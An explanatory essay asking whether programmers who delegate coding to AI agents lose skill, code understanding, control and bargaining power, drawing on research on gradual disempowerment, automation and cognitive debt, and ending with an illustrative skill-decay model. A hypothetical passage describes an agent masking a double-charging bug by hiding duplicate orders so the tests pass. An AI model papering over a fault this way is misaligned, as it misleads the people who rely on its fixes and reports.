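# Does delegating coding to AI agents gradually disempower the programmer?

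## What does it mean to say that programmers are being gradually disempowered?

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any AI seizing power. A January 2025 paper popularized the phrase, applying it to humanity as a whole. People have since used it for individual workers who hand task after task to an AI and suspect they are losing more than the tasks. Programmers are a good case to examine because so many of them now work through coding agents, AI systems that take an instruction in plain language and write, run and change code over many steps.

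A programmer who works this way might start the day with three jobs: fixing a bug that a customer reported, adding an export feature, and replacing an outdated software library. She writes a paragraph or two about each and assigns it to an agent. While she is in a meeting, the agents read the existing code, edit it, run the tests and try again if the tests fail. Each agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code, and she reads the diff, which shows the lines to be added and removed. She accepts the bug fix and sends the export feature back with two comments. The library replacement changes forty files, and she spends most of the afternoon deciding whether to trust it. By six o'clock she has written many instructions and comments in English, and perhaps ten lines of code.

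Delegation here means handing a coding task to an AI so that the person no longer writes the code. Supervision means instructing an agent, reviewing its work and deciding whether to accept it. She spent nearly all of her day supervising.

Real accounts come close to this. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* (2026), Russo, an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, says he has written no implementation code by hand for at least a year. He rarely opens a code file on his own machine and usually first sees the code in the pull request. He still reads the diff as he always did, and he ships more code than ever. He knows nobody who still codes by hand, though the people he knows may be unusual because he works at a San Francisco AI company. According to InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI built ChatGPT's advertising product with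 agents and no human-written code. At a conference in November 2026, OpenAI's Brian Yang described engineers as managers of agents. In Doerrfeld's *One engineer, 50 agents* (2026), a director of engineering at Amazon's cloud business says the work is moving towards planning and design decisions at the outset.

Nobody has a figure for the share of code that agents write across the whole industry, and the partial figures count different things. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, more than 40% of the pull requests in September 2026, or 110 million, began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to company data in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub counted pull requests rather than lines of code, and it regards the number as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data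 shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code as of April, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reported. JetBrains, which sells such tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% were using agents at work at least weekly by the middle of the year, and 68% daily.

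If the share of pull requests drafted by agents more than doubled in half a year, many programmers have probably worked this way only for months. So a decline in skill that takes years to appear would not have appeared yet.

### The thesis about humanity

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Much of the literature on that subject is about either people who misuse AI or an AI that deceives its makers and then takes over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues asked whether such a catastrophe could also happen with AI systems that do as people tell them.

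The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, though imperfectly, and that nothing in the nature of a market or a government guarantees this. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But on this view, people have more influence without deliberate effort, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to school them and keep them productive. A government whose soldiers and police are human must reckon with the chance that they will refuse an order. Wages give people influence too. For more than a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, so workers are also the customers whose wishes firms try to meet.

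AI could remove the need for people. Kulveit and his co-authors expect a company that insists on close human oversight to lose ground to a rival that lets AI decide. Competing states face the same pressure. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because each manager or minister makes a defensible choice, and those who hold out are replaced by those who don't.

As people are needed less, they lose influence. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and consumers carry less weight in it. Strikes lose their force because the workers can be replaced. A government that gets its revenue from AI profits can neglect its citizens, much as the governments of some oil-rich countries, which political scientists call rentier states, answer less to people whose taxes they do not need. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one system will make up for the failure of another. If the state supports people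 who can no longer earn, those people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Eventually, humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

The case rests on reasoning and historical analogy. It appeared at a machine-learning conference in July 2025 as a position paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Position* (2025). In *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are. Its reasons for doubt include that advanced AI might help people solve the problem and that some loss of influence need not end in existential catastrophe.

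All of this concerns humanity's influence over the economy, culture and the state, and has little to do with whether a particular worker can still do a particular job without help. The most closely related idea is what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, the tendency of people and firms to stop investing in human abilities that they expect machines to take over.

### From humanity to one person

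Readers understandably applied the idea of humanity's disempowerment to themselves, since each of them is one of the humans in question. One reader, who had spent five years in business-to-business sales, described doing so in a first-person essay on an internet forum. The writer had taken up AI early and got through to-do lists faster with it, then noticed that they could not remember what they were learning. They came to rely on it to sort their thoughts, set their priorities and find their words, until they could no longer clearly tell their own ideas from the machine's. They found a name for this in Kulveit's work on gradual disempowerment. The essay is about a sales career and doesn't discuss software, but programmers who worry about agents describe much the same unease.

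What carries over from the original thesis is its shape. The steps are small, each is sensible on the day, and at no moment does anyone decide to give something up. The mechanism does not carry over. For Kulveit and colleagues, people lose influence because the systems around them stop needing them, however able they remain; the essay's author described a decline in their own creativity and critical thinking. (Situational disempowerment, a further use of the word, means a person's having false beliefs, value judgments that are not their own, or actions that conflict with their values.)

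### The claim about programmers, link by link

The claim that programmers are being gradually disempowered needs its own mechanism. Usually, the proposed mechanism is roughly that programmers who delegate coding get less practice, so they lose skill, supervise the agents less well, and have less control over the software. If every step holds, the effect should grow over time, because programmers who have become worse at coding have more reason to delegate the next job.

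Each link is a separate claim about cause and effect, and any of them could fail while the others held.

Delegation cuts the time a programmer spends typing code, but whether it cuts practice depends on what counts as practice. Russo reads his diffs, and reading code closely enough to find the fault in it is a kind of practice, possibly a better kind than writing one more routine that checks a web form. Programmers can also keep some tasks for themselves. Senior engineers who wrote little code even before agents existed, because meetings and reviews took up their days, had less practice to lose.

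People forget some skills faster than others when they stop practicing. A programmer might forget the exact names of library functions within weeks but still sense decades later why a certain design will cause trouble. A student who delegates from the first week of the course has nothing yet to forget. So less practice may lead to less skill for some abilities and some people but not for others, and only tests with the AI switched off can show which.

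The claim that programmers who lose coding skill also become worse at supervising agents assumes, often implicitly, that checking code draws on the same ability as writing it. The premise is plausible, because a reviewer who could not have written a piece of code will presumably find it harder to notice what is missing from it. But programmers also have ways to supervise besides reading the code. Yang described layers of testing and the use of sandboxes, closed environments that limit the damage an agent can do. If such methods catch most errors, a decline in the reviewer's skill matters less, and if agents improve faster than their reviewers decline, the software may not suffer at all.

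Review has become the bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and compared how their work changed. Agents raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry through to the firms' output, because reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Longer reviews could mean that reviewers are losing skill, but they could equally mean that competent reviewers have more code to read, and worse code, than before.

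Weak supervision lets through changes that nobody wanted, which is a loss of control in the ordinary sense. The size of the loss depends on whether someone notices in time, since programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can usually restore them. It also depends on how much control the programmer had to begin with, which is little for an employee who builds what a product manager asks for in a language the firm chose years ago.

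Programmers can also lose control while keeping all their skills, which the chain leaves out. Rojas reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests on GitHub change more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest. Even an excellent reviewer with fifty of them waiting will approve some without checking them properly. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about whole economies, where AI labour may become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. Dubey, who runs a small web agency where agents write a large share of the code, worries in *Developer's Job When AI Agents Write the Code* (2026) about turning capable people into tired reviewers who read machine output all day, a problem that more practice at writing code would not fix.

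### What there is to lose

"Disempowered" is a broad word, and under it people tend to run together at least four things that a programmer might lose.

Unaided skill is how well a programmer does a task with no AI available, and it goes with them from job to job. Code understanding is knowing what a particular program contains, how it behaves and why its makers built it that way. A mediocre programmer can understand a system they have looked after for ten years far better than a superb programmer understands one that an agent wrote last week.

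Control over software is the ability to decide what a program does and to enforce that decision, which includes stopping or reversing a change. This control can grow even as a programmer loses unaided skill. Agents let small teams do very large jobs, and people often cite the rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, as an example. A person who can get such a job done has gained a power over software that typing speed never gave them.

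Bargaining power is programmers' ability to get better pay, better conditions or a say in decisions because their employer would struggle without them. Of the four, it is closest to the original thesis because it depends on being needed. It can change independently of skill. If agents do enough of the work, a firm may dismiss a programmer whose skills haven't declined. It may also pay more for a programmer who has become worse at coding by hand but can be trusted to judge which of the agents' changes are safe to release.

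Felt loss is a programmer's own sense of having become less competent, while actual loss is a fall in unaided skill that a test would show. Either can occur without the other. A programmer may feel slow and stupid on the first morning without an agent and be back to normal by lunch, or may feel more capable than ever because the agents' output is so good, while their own ability declines. The essayist from sales, for example, was convinced that something was slipping away, but drafted an essay without AI, their first in six years, and found that they could still do it.

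## Is losing a coding skill the same as losing power?

If a test showed that a programmer coded worse without AI after a year of delegating, it would still be unclear whether she had lost any power, because people often lose skills and never miss them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes losses of skill that disempower a person from losses that don't. The paper is mostly about people who discuss their private lives with a chatbot, but the distinction is useful for programming too.

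### Three ways to be disempowered

Sharma and colleagues define situational disempowerment by three conditions: false beliefs, borrowed value judgments and actions against one's values. They call it "situational" because they judge people within their circumstances. A prisoner has fewer options than a millionaire, but both can see their situation clearly and act on their own values within it.

Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly persuade her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. Or she might have the facts right, but the AI might nudge her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above conservation, though those aren't her real priorities. Or she might know the facts and what she values but be short of time, and ask the AI to write her comment to the authorities, which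 then fails to express her view. This last case is the closest to delegated coding. In a footnote, Sharma and colleagues include actions that others take on a person's behalf, which would cover the changes an agent makes to a program.

The woman who delegated her comment could have written it herself, but the comment disempowered her anyway. Sharma and colleagues therefore define situational disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities, and they accept that, by this definition, "deskilling is not necessarily disempowering." Someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains GPS still knows where the ship is and can steer it to port. They make an exception for skills that are integral to seeing the world accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on those values. Losing one of these does disempower a person.

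This exception needs a little stretching to apply to software. By values, Sharma and colleagues mean principles that guide a person across many situations, and wanting a report sorted by date isn't such a principle. But we can adapt the exception to programmers by asking whether losing a skill would leave them with false beliefs about the software or unable to make it do what they want. The answer varies a good deal between coding skills.

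### Four skills put to the test

Recalling syntax, the spelling and punctuation that a programming language requires, is the coding skill most like navigating by the stars. A programmer who has forgotten how to write the command that formats a date can look it up or have the agent write it, and she can usually still read the line. If the spelling is wrong, the program will often fail at once. Forgetting the syntax doesn't leave her with a false belief, and she still gets the date format she wanted.

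By this test, programmers lose power when they forget what code means, but not when they only forget how to write it from memory. In Python, for example, `==` checks whether two lists have the same contents, while `is` checks whether they are the same list in memory. A programmer who forgets the difference can read a line of code, approve it and be wrong about what it does.

To debug a program, a programmer guesses why it isn't behaving as intended, checks the guess against what the program does, and tries again if the guess is wrong. Debugging is therefore largely a way of correcting her own false beliefs. For example, if an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, an agent might change the order page to hide duplicate orders, and the tests might pass. A programmer who can't debug may not notice that this fails to explain the two withdrawals from the customer's bank account, and may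 tell her boss that she has fixed the problem.

She may not need to debug by hand to avoid this, though. The bank records would show the second charge to anyone who looked, and the agent may well be better than she is at tracing the cause once someone points out that the symptom persists. But she does need to keep one part of debugging, the ability to tell when an explanation doesn't fit the facts. *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (Feng, Damevski and colleagues, 2026), based on a panel discussion among academic and industry experts, similarly argues that people who supervise AI need enough grounding to debug and to recognize when a tool has gone wrong. It leaves open how much is enough, and one panel couldn't settle that. But debugging and code reading are also among the abilities that programmers may already be losing, according to *Agents That Teach* (2026).

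Reading code for security faults fails the test more clearly, because a security fault may never show in ordinary use. Suppose an agent builds a page that displays a customer's invoice based on a number in the web address. Every customer who clicks the link sees the right invoice, but the page never checks who the visitor is, so anyone who changes the number can read another customer's invoice. The programmer sees that the page works and wrongly believes that it keeps invoices private. If she cares about her customers' privacy, she has acted against her values by releasing it.

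*From Producing to Validating* (2026) points out in its account of freelancers that generated code contains insecure patterns that someone has to catch before release. It adds that catching a plausible-looking bug can take more seniority than writing the function from scratch. A large firm may also have automated scanners and specialist reviewers to catch these faults, but a freelancer may have neither. Many programmers were never good at spotting such faults, so they may have little of this skill to lose. The danger for them is that they never acquire it, which isn't deskilling but could leave them with the same false beliefs.

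Choosing an architecture means deciding how to divide a system into parts, where to keep its data and which outside services to rely on. It is the only one of the four skills that regularly involves a person's own value judgments. A team that builds an app for a counselling service might store clients' messages on its own machines, which costs more, or with an outside company, which is quicker but means trusting that company with private information. Sharma and colleagues count ranking competing values as value-laden, which surely includes this choice. If an agent picks the outside company because that is the usual way to build such an app, and the programmer doesn't realize there was a decision to make, the software goes against what she would have wanted.

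Many architectural choices have nothing to do with values, and an employee often doesn't get to make them. An agent can also help by suggesting alternatives the programmer hadn't thought of. Software professionals in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) said that AI gave them more possible solutions, but that they remained responsible for working out which was technically appropriate. To do that, a programmer has to foresee the problems each option will cause in two years, and a bad architectural choice is much harder to undo than a mistake in a single function.

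By this test, a programmer can forget syntax without much concern. She should worry about losing her other coding skills to the extent that no colleague, test or second tool would reveal what she can no longer see herself.

### What 1.5 million conversations can and can't show

Sharma and colleagues also measured how often AI use might disempower people. They randomly sampled about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chat service of Anthropic, the AI company where Sharma and McCain worked when they wrote the paper. They could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they rated the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself. A small AI model first discarded the conversations that seemed irrelevant, which left about 110,000, or 7%. A larger model then rated each of these from none to severe on three scales,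 for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions.

About 40% of all the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment on any scale. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The method can't support the conclusion that delegating code is almost harmless. The small model that filtered conversations had instructions to discard purely technical work, including debugging, generating and reviewing code, so most ordinary delegation never reached the rating stage. Sharma and colleagues checked the filter and found that it kept almost 90% of the conversations that the full scales rated moderate or severe on some measure. But that shows only that the filter agreed with the scales, and the scales already classify technical help as harmless.

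Someone who uses AI purely as a technical tool, for example to write code, scores "none" on the scale for actions. On the scale for beliefs, incorrect code counts as a failed task, not a distortion of reality, so the figures would not change if a programmer left the chat convinced that a broken function works. Under the rating instructions, whether the user ought to be developing their own skills is also disregarded. In one worked example, a student hands in a science paper that the AI wrote. According to the instructions, this could undermine the student's learning, but the distortion of action is still "none".

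Sharma and colleagues rated reliance on AI separately, but they did not count heavy use for coding as reliance unless the user showed distress or couldn't function without the AI. A key question in their guidance is what happens when the AI is unavailable. That is a good question to ask about programmers, but a transcript of someone using the AI rarely shows the answer. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation on its own, so they could not have seen a skill fade over a year of conversations.

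All of this is reasonable in a study that was looking mainly for delusions, moral verdicts and scripted messages to romantic partners. The figure for software suggests that conversations about code seldom involve any of these. It provides very little evidence about whether people are forgetting how to debug, because Sharma and colleagues decided in advance not to measure the loss of a skill by itself.

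### Does it matter what you could do without help?

Suppose two programmers have agents that deliver equally good software, but only one of them could repair it without an agent. If both understand their situation and get what they want, a framework based on outcomes treats them as equally empowered, though many people would feel that the one who can repair the software has something the other lacks.

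*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, is closer to that intuition. It defines human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by acting on one's surroundings, and it counts encouraging people to learn as one way to support agency. In the tests of this behaviour, a simulated user, typically a student, asks for guidance without the answer, and an assistant that gives the answer anyway loses seven points out of ten. The tests don't cover a programmer who hands an agent a bug, because she is asking for the fix rather than guidance. The definition also doesn't require people to exercise this capacity without help. On a plain reading, a programmer who can build things with agents that she could never have built alone has more capacity to shape her future than before.

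Anyone who thinks unaided skill matters must therefore explain why help from an agent shouldn't count. Grey and Segerie (2025) offer one reason in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where they describe enfeeblement, the gradual erosion of human abilities through overdependence on AI. As with gradual disempowerment, each act of delegation makes sense on its own. One ability they think is at risk is recognizing when the AI's recommendations are inappropriate. People who lose it depend on the AI more, get less practice and decline further, until going back becomes practically impossible.

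Grey and Segerie also use GPS as an example, but as a warning. They say it has weakened people's spatial reasoning and expect AI to weaken writing, analysis and decision-making in a similar way. Their warning is compatible with the example from Sharma and colleagues, which is about a different ability, finding a position from the stars, a job GPS does better. Someone could lose that ability and still have the spatial reasoning that makes a driver suspicious when the device sends her north to reach a town she knows lies to the south.

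Sharma and colleagues could accept most of this, since a driver who no longer notices an absurd route has lost a skill she needed to see her situation accurately. The dispute is then mainly about how often delegation damages that kind of skill. Grey and Segerie argue by analogy and have no measurements of programmers. That leaves the programmer who can still tell good software from bad but could no longer produce it without the agent. She still sees her situation accurately, and she gets what she wants as long as the service is available.

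### Well served and still dependent

Republicanism, a long tradition in political philosophy named after the Roman republic, holds that such dependence can make a person less free even if nothing ever goes wrong. The Romans thought that a slave with an indulgent master was unfree even if he did as he pleased for years, because he could do so only while the master allowed it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done much to revive this idea. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the modern example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her speak at election time, so that she says what she likes only with the employer's permission. For Pettit, a person is dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not they use that power. To interfere is to remove an option, replace it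 with a worse one (for instance, by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these.

The coding agent doesn't fit the role of master very well, because Pettit requires that a dominating party be aware of its power, and the programmer can switch the agent off. The company that supplies the agent fits better, because it could withdraw the model she relies on, raise the price, or restrict what the model will do. Feng and colleagues raise this concern when they distinguish access to code from control over it. They argue that a small number of organizations control the models, data centres, prices and safety filters, so people may gain the ability to build software while losing the ability to inspect, repair or contest what that software depends on.

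Unaided skill matters here because a programmer who can go back to writing code by hand, however slowly, can turn down a supplier's bad terms. Without that skill, the supplier has more power over her, although she may not have noticed any change in her daily work.

Someone can accept Pettit's theory and still doubt that it condemns coding agents. A programmer who could switch to a rival's agent in an afternoon also has a way out, even if they can't code by hand. Pettit doesn't require complete protection either. He allows that some penalties are too trivial to matter and that social norms can sometimes restrain the powerful without help from the law, and competition might plausibly restrain suppliers to some extent too. He also reserves his most serious charge, that someone dominates a person and not just a choice, for cases that affect basic liberties such as managing one's own affairs or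 entering contracts. Choosing a coding tool is not a basic liberty, though earning a living at one's trade is closer to being one.

Other people reject the theory itself. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, acknowledges philosophers who prefer to define freedom as the absence of interference. On their view, a programmer with a reliable agent at a fair price has lost no freedom, and would lose some only if the company actually interfered with her. Another objection comes from a debate about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, used Pettit's theory to argue that even a kind superintelligence would dominate humanity, because people could not stop it if it changed its mind. The philosopher Luck replies in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* that losing freedom in this way need not be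 bad if the powerful agent tries to give people as much freedom as possible, a standard few would expect a software company to meet.

Sparrow takes from Pettit the condition that power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can effectively contest it. This condition applies to coding agents, although Sparrow's argument as a whole doesn't transfer directly, since a programmer can reject what they produce. A programmer contests an agent's work by refusing its pull request. She can always do that, but to refuse for a good reason she has to understand what is wrong, which takes some of the skill that delegation may weaken.

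The commonsense reply is that everyone depends on specialists. Programmers rely on dentists and chipmakers, and long before agents existed they used compilers to translate their code for the machine without knowing how compilers worked. If that kind of dependence made people unfree, nobody would be free. Pettit agrees that freedom doesn't require self-sufficiency. He prefers the old word "independency" to "independence" because a free person is independent of another's will but may need other people's help as much as anyone.

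The reply works, but it raises the question of what protects people from the specialists they depend on. Sharma and colleagues discuss doctors, who control patients' access to medicines and much of what patients understand about their own health. Medicine protects patients through doctors' long ethical training and the principle that patients decide for themselves, and patients can usually get a second opinion. The protections around coding agents are newer and weaker. Feng and colleagues report that software firms are still working out when to trust AI and how much human review is enough.

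The reply also treats the programmer as a customer, but most people rely on her as the specialist. A clinic that hires her to build its booking system depends on her to know whether the system is safe. In *Technostress in the Age of AI*, 22 participants described changes such as knowing less about AI-made code and having less control over what the AI changed, while they remained responsible for the software. These are their own impressions, and nobody tested whether they actually understood less. But if the clinic's programmer can no longer tell whether the system exposes patients' records, the clinic has lost a safeguard too, even though its staff could never read code.

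## How could delegation wear down a programmer's skill?

The clinic's programmer could overlook the exposed records for any of three reasons. She may never have learned to spot this kind of fault, because agents were already correcting her mistakes when she started out. She may have once been able to spot it but lost the ability through lack of practice. Or she may know as much about security as ever but too little about this booking system, because an agent wrote it. More coding practice wouldn't teach her how an unfamiliar system works, so this third problem is different from getting rusty.

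### Mistakes a beginner never makes

People learn much of programming by making mistakes. Suppose a beginner writes a loop that should send ten reminder emails, and it sends eleven. She has to work out what she misunderstood about how loops count, and she will probably make that mistake less often afterwards. While looking for the cause, she also reads documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, and she remembers some of it. *Agents That Teach* calls this incidental learning, the knowledge people pick up without meaning to while they struggle with a problem.

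If an agent writes a loop for a programmer, it may make the same mistake she would have made, then fix it after a test fails and before she opens the pull request. She doesn't learn that she would have been wrong, because she never had to predict how the code would behave. She may agree with every line of the finished loop, but that is much easier than writing a correct one herself.

The software company Infobip looked for this effect among its former engineering interns. According to LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026), interns from summer 2023 or earlier rated their technical growth at 2.50 points on average, while those from winter 2024 onwards rated theirs at 1.56. This is weak evidence about AI, because the interns rated themselves and the earlier ones may have had more years to grow.

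Some mistakes teach a programmer little. A beginner can lose an afternoon to a misspelled file name, and an agent that catches the misspelling frees her to work on a harder problem that might teach her more. She may lose that benefit if she delegates the harder problem too.

### Skills that go unused

Someone who learned to code before agents existed has already made those mistakes, but she can forget what she learned from them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens to the operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail.

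An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again. The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. She may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction. Her knowledge suffers too, because people recall best what they use often.

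Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that automating the easy parts of a job makes the hard parts harder, because people lose the practice the easy parts gave them. A programmer whose agents fix nineteen bugs out of twenty is left with the one they couldn't fix, such as a payment that fails only when two customers buy the last ticket at the same instant, and she has to fix it without having worked on the other nineteen. Bainbridge also points out that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they learned doing the work by hand, which later generations can't be expected to have.

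Reviewing code differs from monitoring a plant in ways that should help the programmer. She can take her time over a pull request, whereas a plant can go out of control in seconds. Bainbridge's operators watched instruments on which almost nothing happened, which nobody does well for more than about half an hour, but a reviewer gets new code all day. Agents also still make mistakes for her to find, and Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience as part of their normal work. The most successful automation rarely needs help, so its operators may need the most training. Better agents could therefore make their supervisors' skills decline faster, because fewer changes would contain mistakes to find.

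Bainbridge based her argument on studies of operators and examples from industry, and had no measurements of programmers. Researchers have since measured skill decay in pilots and doctors.

### A program that nobody understands

A programmer can keep all her general skills and still lose her understanding of a particular program. Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that this understanding, which programmers build up as they work, is the main product of programming and that the code is secondary. He called it a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, a person has a theory of an activity if she can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

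Someone who has the theory of the clinic's booking system can say which part of the clinic's work each piece of the program serves and why each piece is as it is, for example why cancelled appointments stay in the database. When the clinic asks for video appointments, she can also see whether they resemble visits or phone calls, and so where in the program they belong. Naur thought no set of rules could capture this sense of similarity, so nobody could fully write it down.

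His main example was a compiler built by one group of programmers, which a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full code with notes, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases they proposed additions that ignored what the compiler could already do and would have ruined its structure. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Later programmers took over the second group's compiler without the first group's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original design useless.

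Naur argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, though the code may keep running for years. This becomes clear when the program needs a change and nobody can make it intelligently. He thought it strictly impossible to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and he usually preferred to throw the code away and let a new team start over.

Naur worried about programmers leaving. With agents, a program could be dead in his sense on the day of its release, because nobody ever had its theory. The computer scientist Storey (2026) connected his idea to AI under the name "cognitive debt", a variation on "technical debt", which is what programmers call shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. In a course Storey taught, student teams built products quickly, and by the seventh or eighth week one team couldn't make even simple changes without breaking something.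 The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together.

LeadDev traces Storey's first use of the term "cognitive debt" to that course, in October 2025. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had already used it in a study of people who wrote essays with AI, and Storey's own post described it as gaining traction. Storey (2026), *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, gives it a distinct meaning for software, the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. Storey argues that writing even messy code gives a person at least a partial picture of how it works, while accepting an agent's code may not. Willison (2026), a programmer, also applies the term to developers who can no longer keep a reliable picture of what their software does.

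One student team is weak evidence, since students lost track of their projects long before AI. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources and found many similar accounts. In these accounts, the code worked and passed its tests, so the problem went unnoticed until someone had to change or explain the program. The review's search terms included "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so it naturally found people with that complaint, and it didn't try to estimate how common the complaint is.

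Tavantzis and colleagues define cognitive debt more precisely, as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. A team that will throw away a prototype next week needs to understand very little of it. Haldar's *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* compares cognitive debt to a mortgage, which people take on deliberately to get something sooner, but which can also ruin them. Other critics say that cognitive debt is just poor engineering, which clear specifications and careful reviews would prevent. In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) agrees in principle but replies that AI makes it so easy to add code that even disciplined teams must deliberately limit how much they add.

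Agents might supply some of the missing theory. An agent can read the booking system in minutes and explain what each part does, which few people could do when Naur wrote in 1985. But it can't tell why the clinic keeps cancelled appointments unless someone recorded the reason. Storey is less strict than Naur and thinks that documents, tests and even AI agents can hold part of a system's theory. She also suggests having an agent rebuild a feature in a different way so that the team understands it again, a less laborious version of Naur's advice to start afresh. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) notes that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

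Naur also concluded that if the theory of a program exists only in programmers' heads, an employer can't easily replace them, and he thought they should have permanent positions with a status like that of lawyers. A programmer who has never built the theory of her employer's software can't use this argument to bargain for her job.

### The paradox of supervision

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about these changes in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code, from February and August of that year.

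In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff reported that on average they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. Staff gave the earlier figures from memory, and for the earlier share of work they could choose only between bands of 20 percentage points. The transcripts show the same trend over six months. The agent's longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average, and human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

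Even so, more than half the staff said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They mostly supervised Claude, often closely. Debugging was the most common daily use, reported by 55% of staff. One engineer explained that programmers who debug a hard problem themselves read a lot that doesn't help solve it, but learn how the system works along the way. They might miss that learning now that Claude goes straight to the problem.

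Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by overusing it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One security engineer said that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior, and that only someone with experience would have seen the danger. Another engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to code alone.

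Their colleagues disagreed about how much this matters. One said that testing ideas faster had helped them learn faster. Another admitted that their skills were declining but said they no longer needed those skills and could get them back. A third objected that "getting rusty" assumes coding will someday return to the way it was, and didn't think it would.

The study reports what engineers believed about their own skills, which it did not test. They answered under their own names to their employer, which sells Claude, and the interviewees were the first 53 to respond. That probably encouraged praise for Claude, which makes the worries they reported a little more credible. They used models that Anthropic has since replaced, so they may have delegated less than engineers do now.

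Some programmers did certain tasks without Claude to maintain their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control.

The supervision paradox is a serious problem if supervising teaches a programmer almost nothing, because the skill she needs for it then fades. It is hardly a problem if supervising is good practice, because she can maintain the skill by using it.

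### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows how much depends on this. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let s be a programmer's unaided skill, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. Each month it changes by

a·p·(1 − s) − b·s

The first part is learning. It grows with practice, p, and shrinks as she approaches perfection and has less left to learn. The second part is forgetting, which takes away a fixed fraction of her skill. The constants a and b set the speed of each. Practice is

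p = (1 − d) + r·d

where d is the share of her coding that she delegates, and r is how much an hour of supervising trains her compared with an hour of writing. If r is 0, supervising teaches her nothing. If r is 1, it is as good as writing the code herself.

Her skill stops changing when learning and forgetting balance, at s = a·p / (a·p + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, her skill settles at 0.75 if she delegates nothing (p = 1). If she delegates 90% of her coding and supervising teaches her nothing, p is 0.1 and her skill settles at 0.23. If she delegates the same 90% but supervising teaches her 30% as much as writing code, p is 0.37 and her skill settles at 0.53.

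| Share delegated | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

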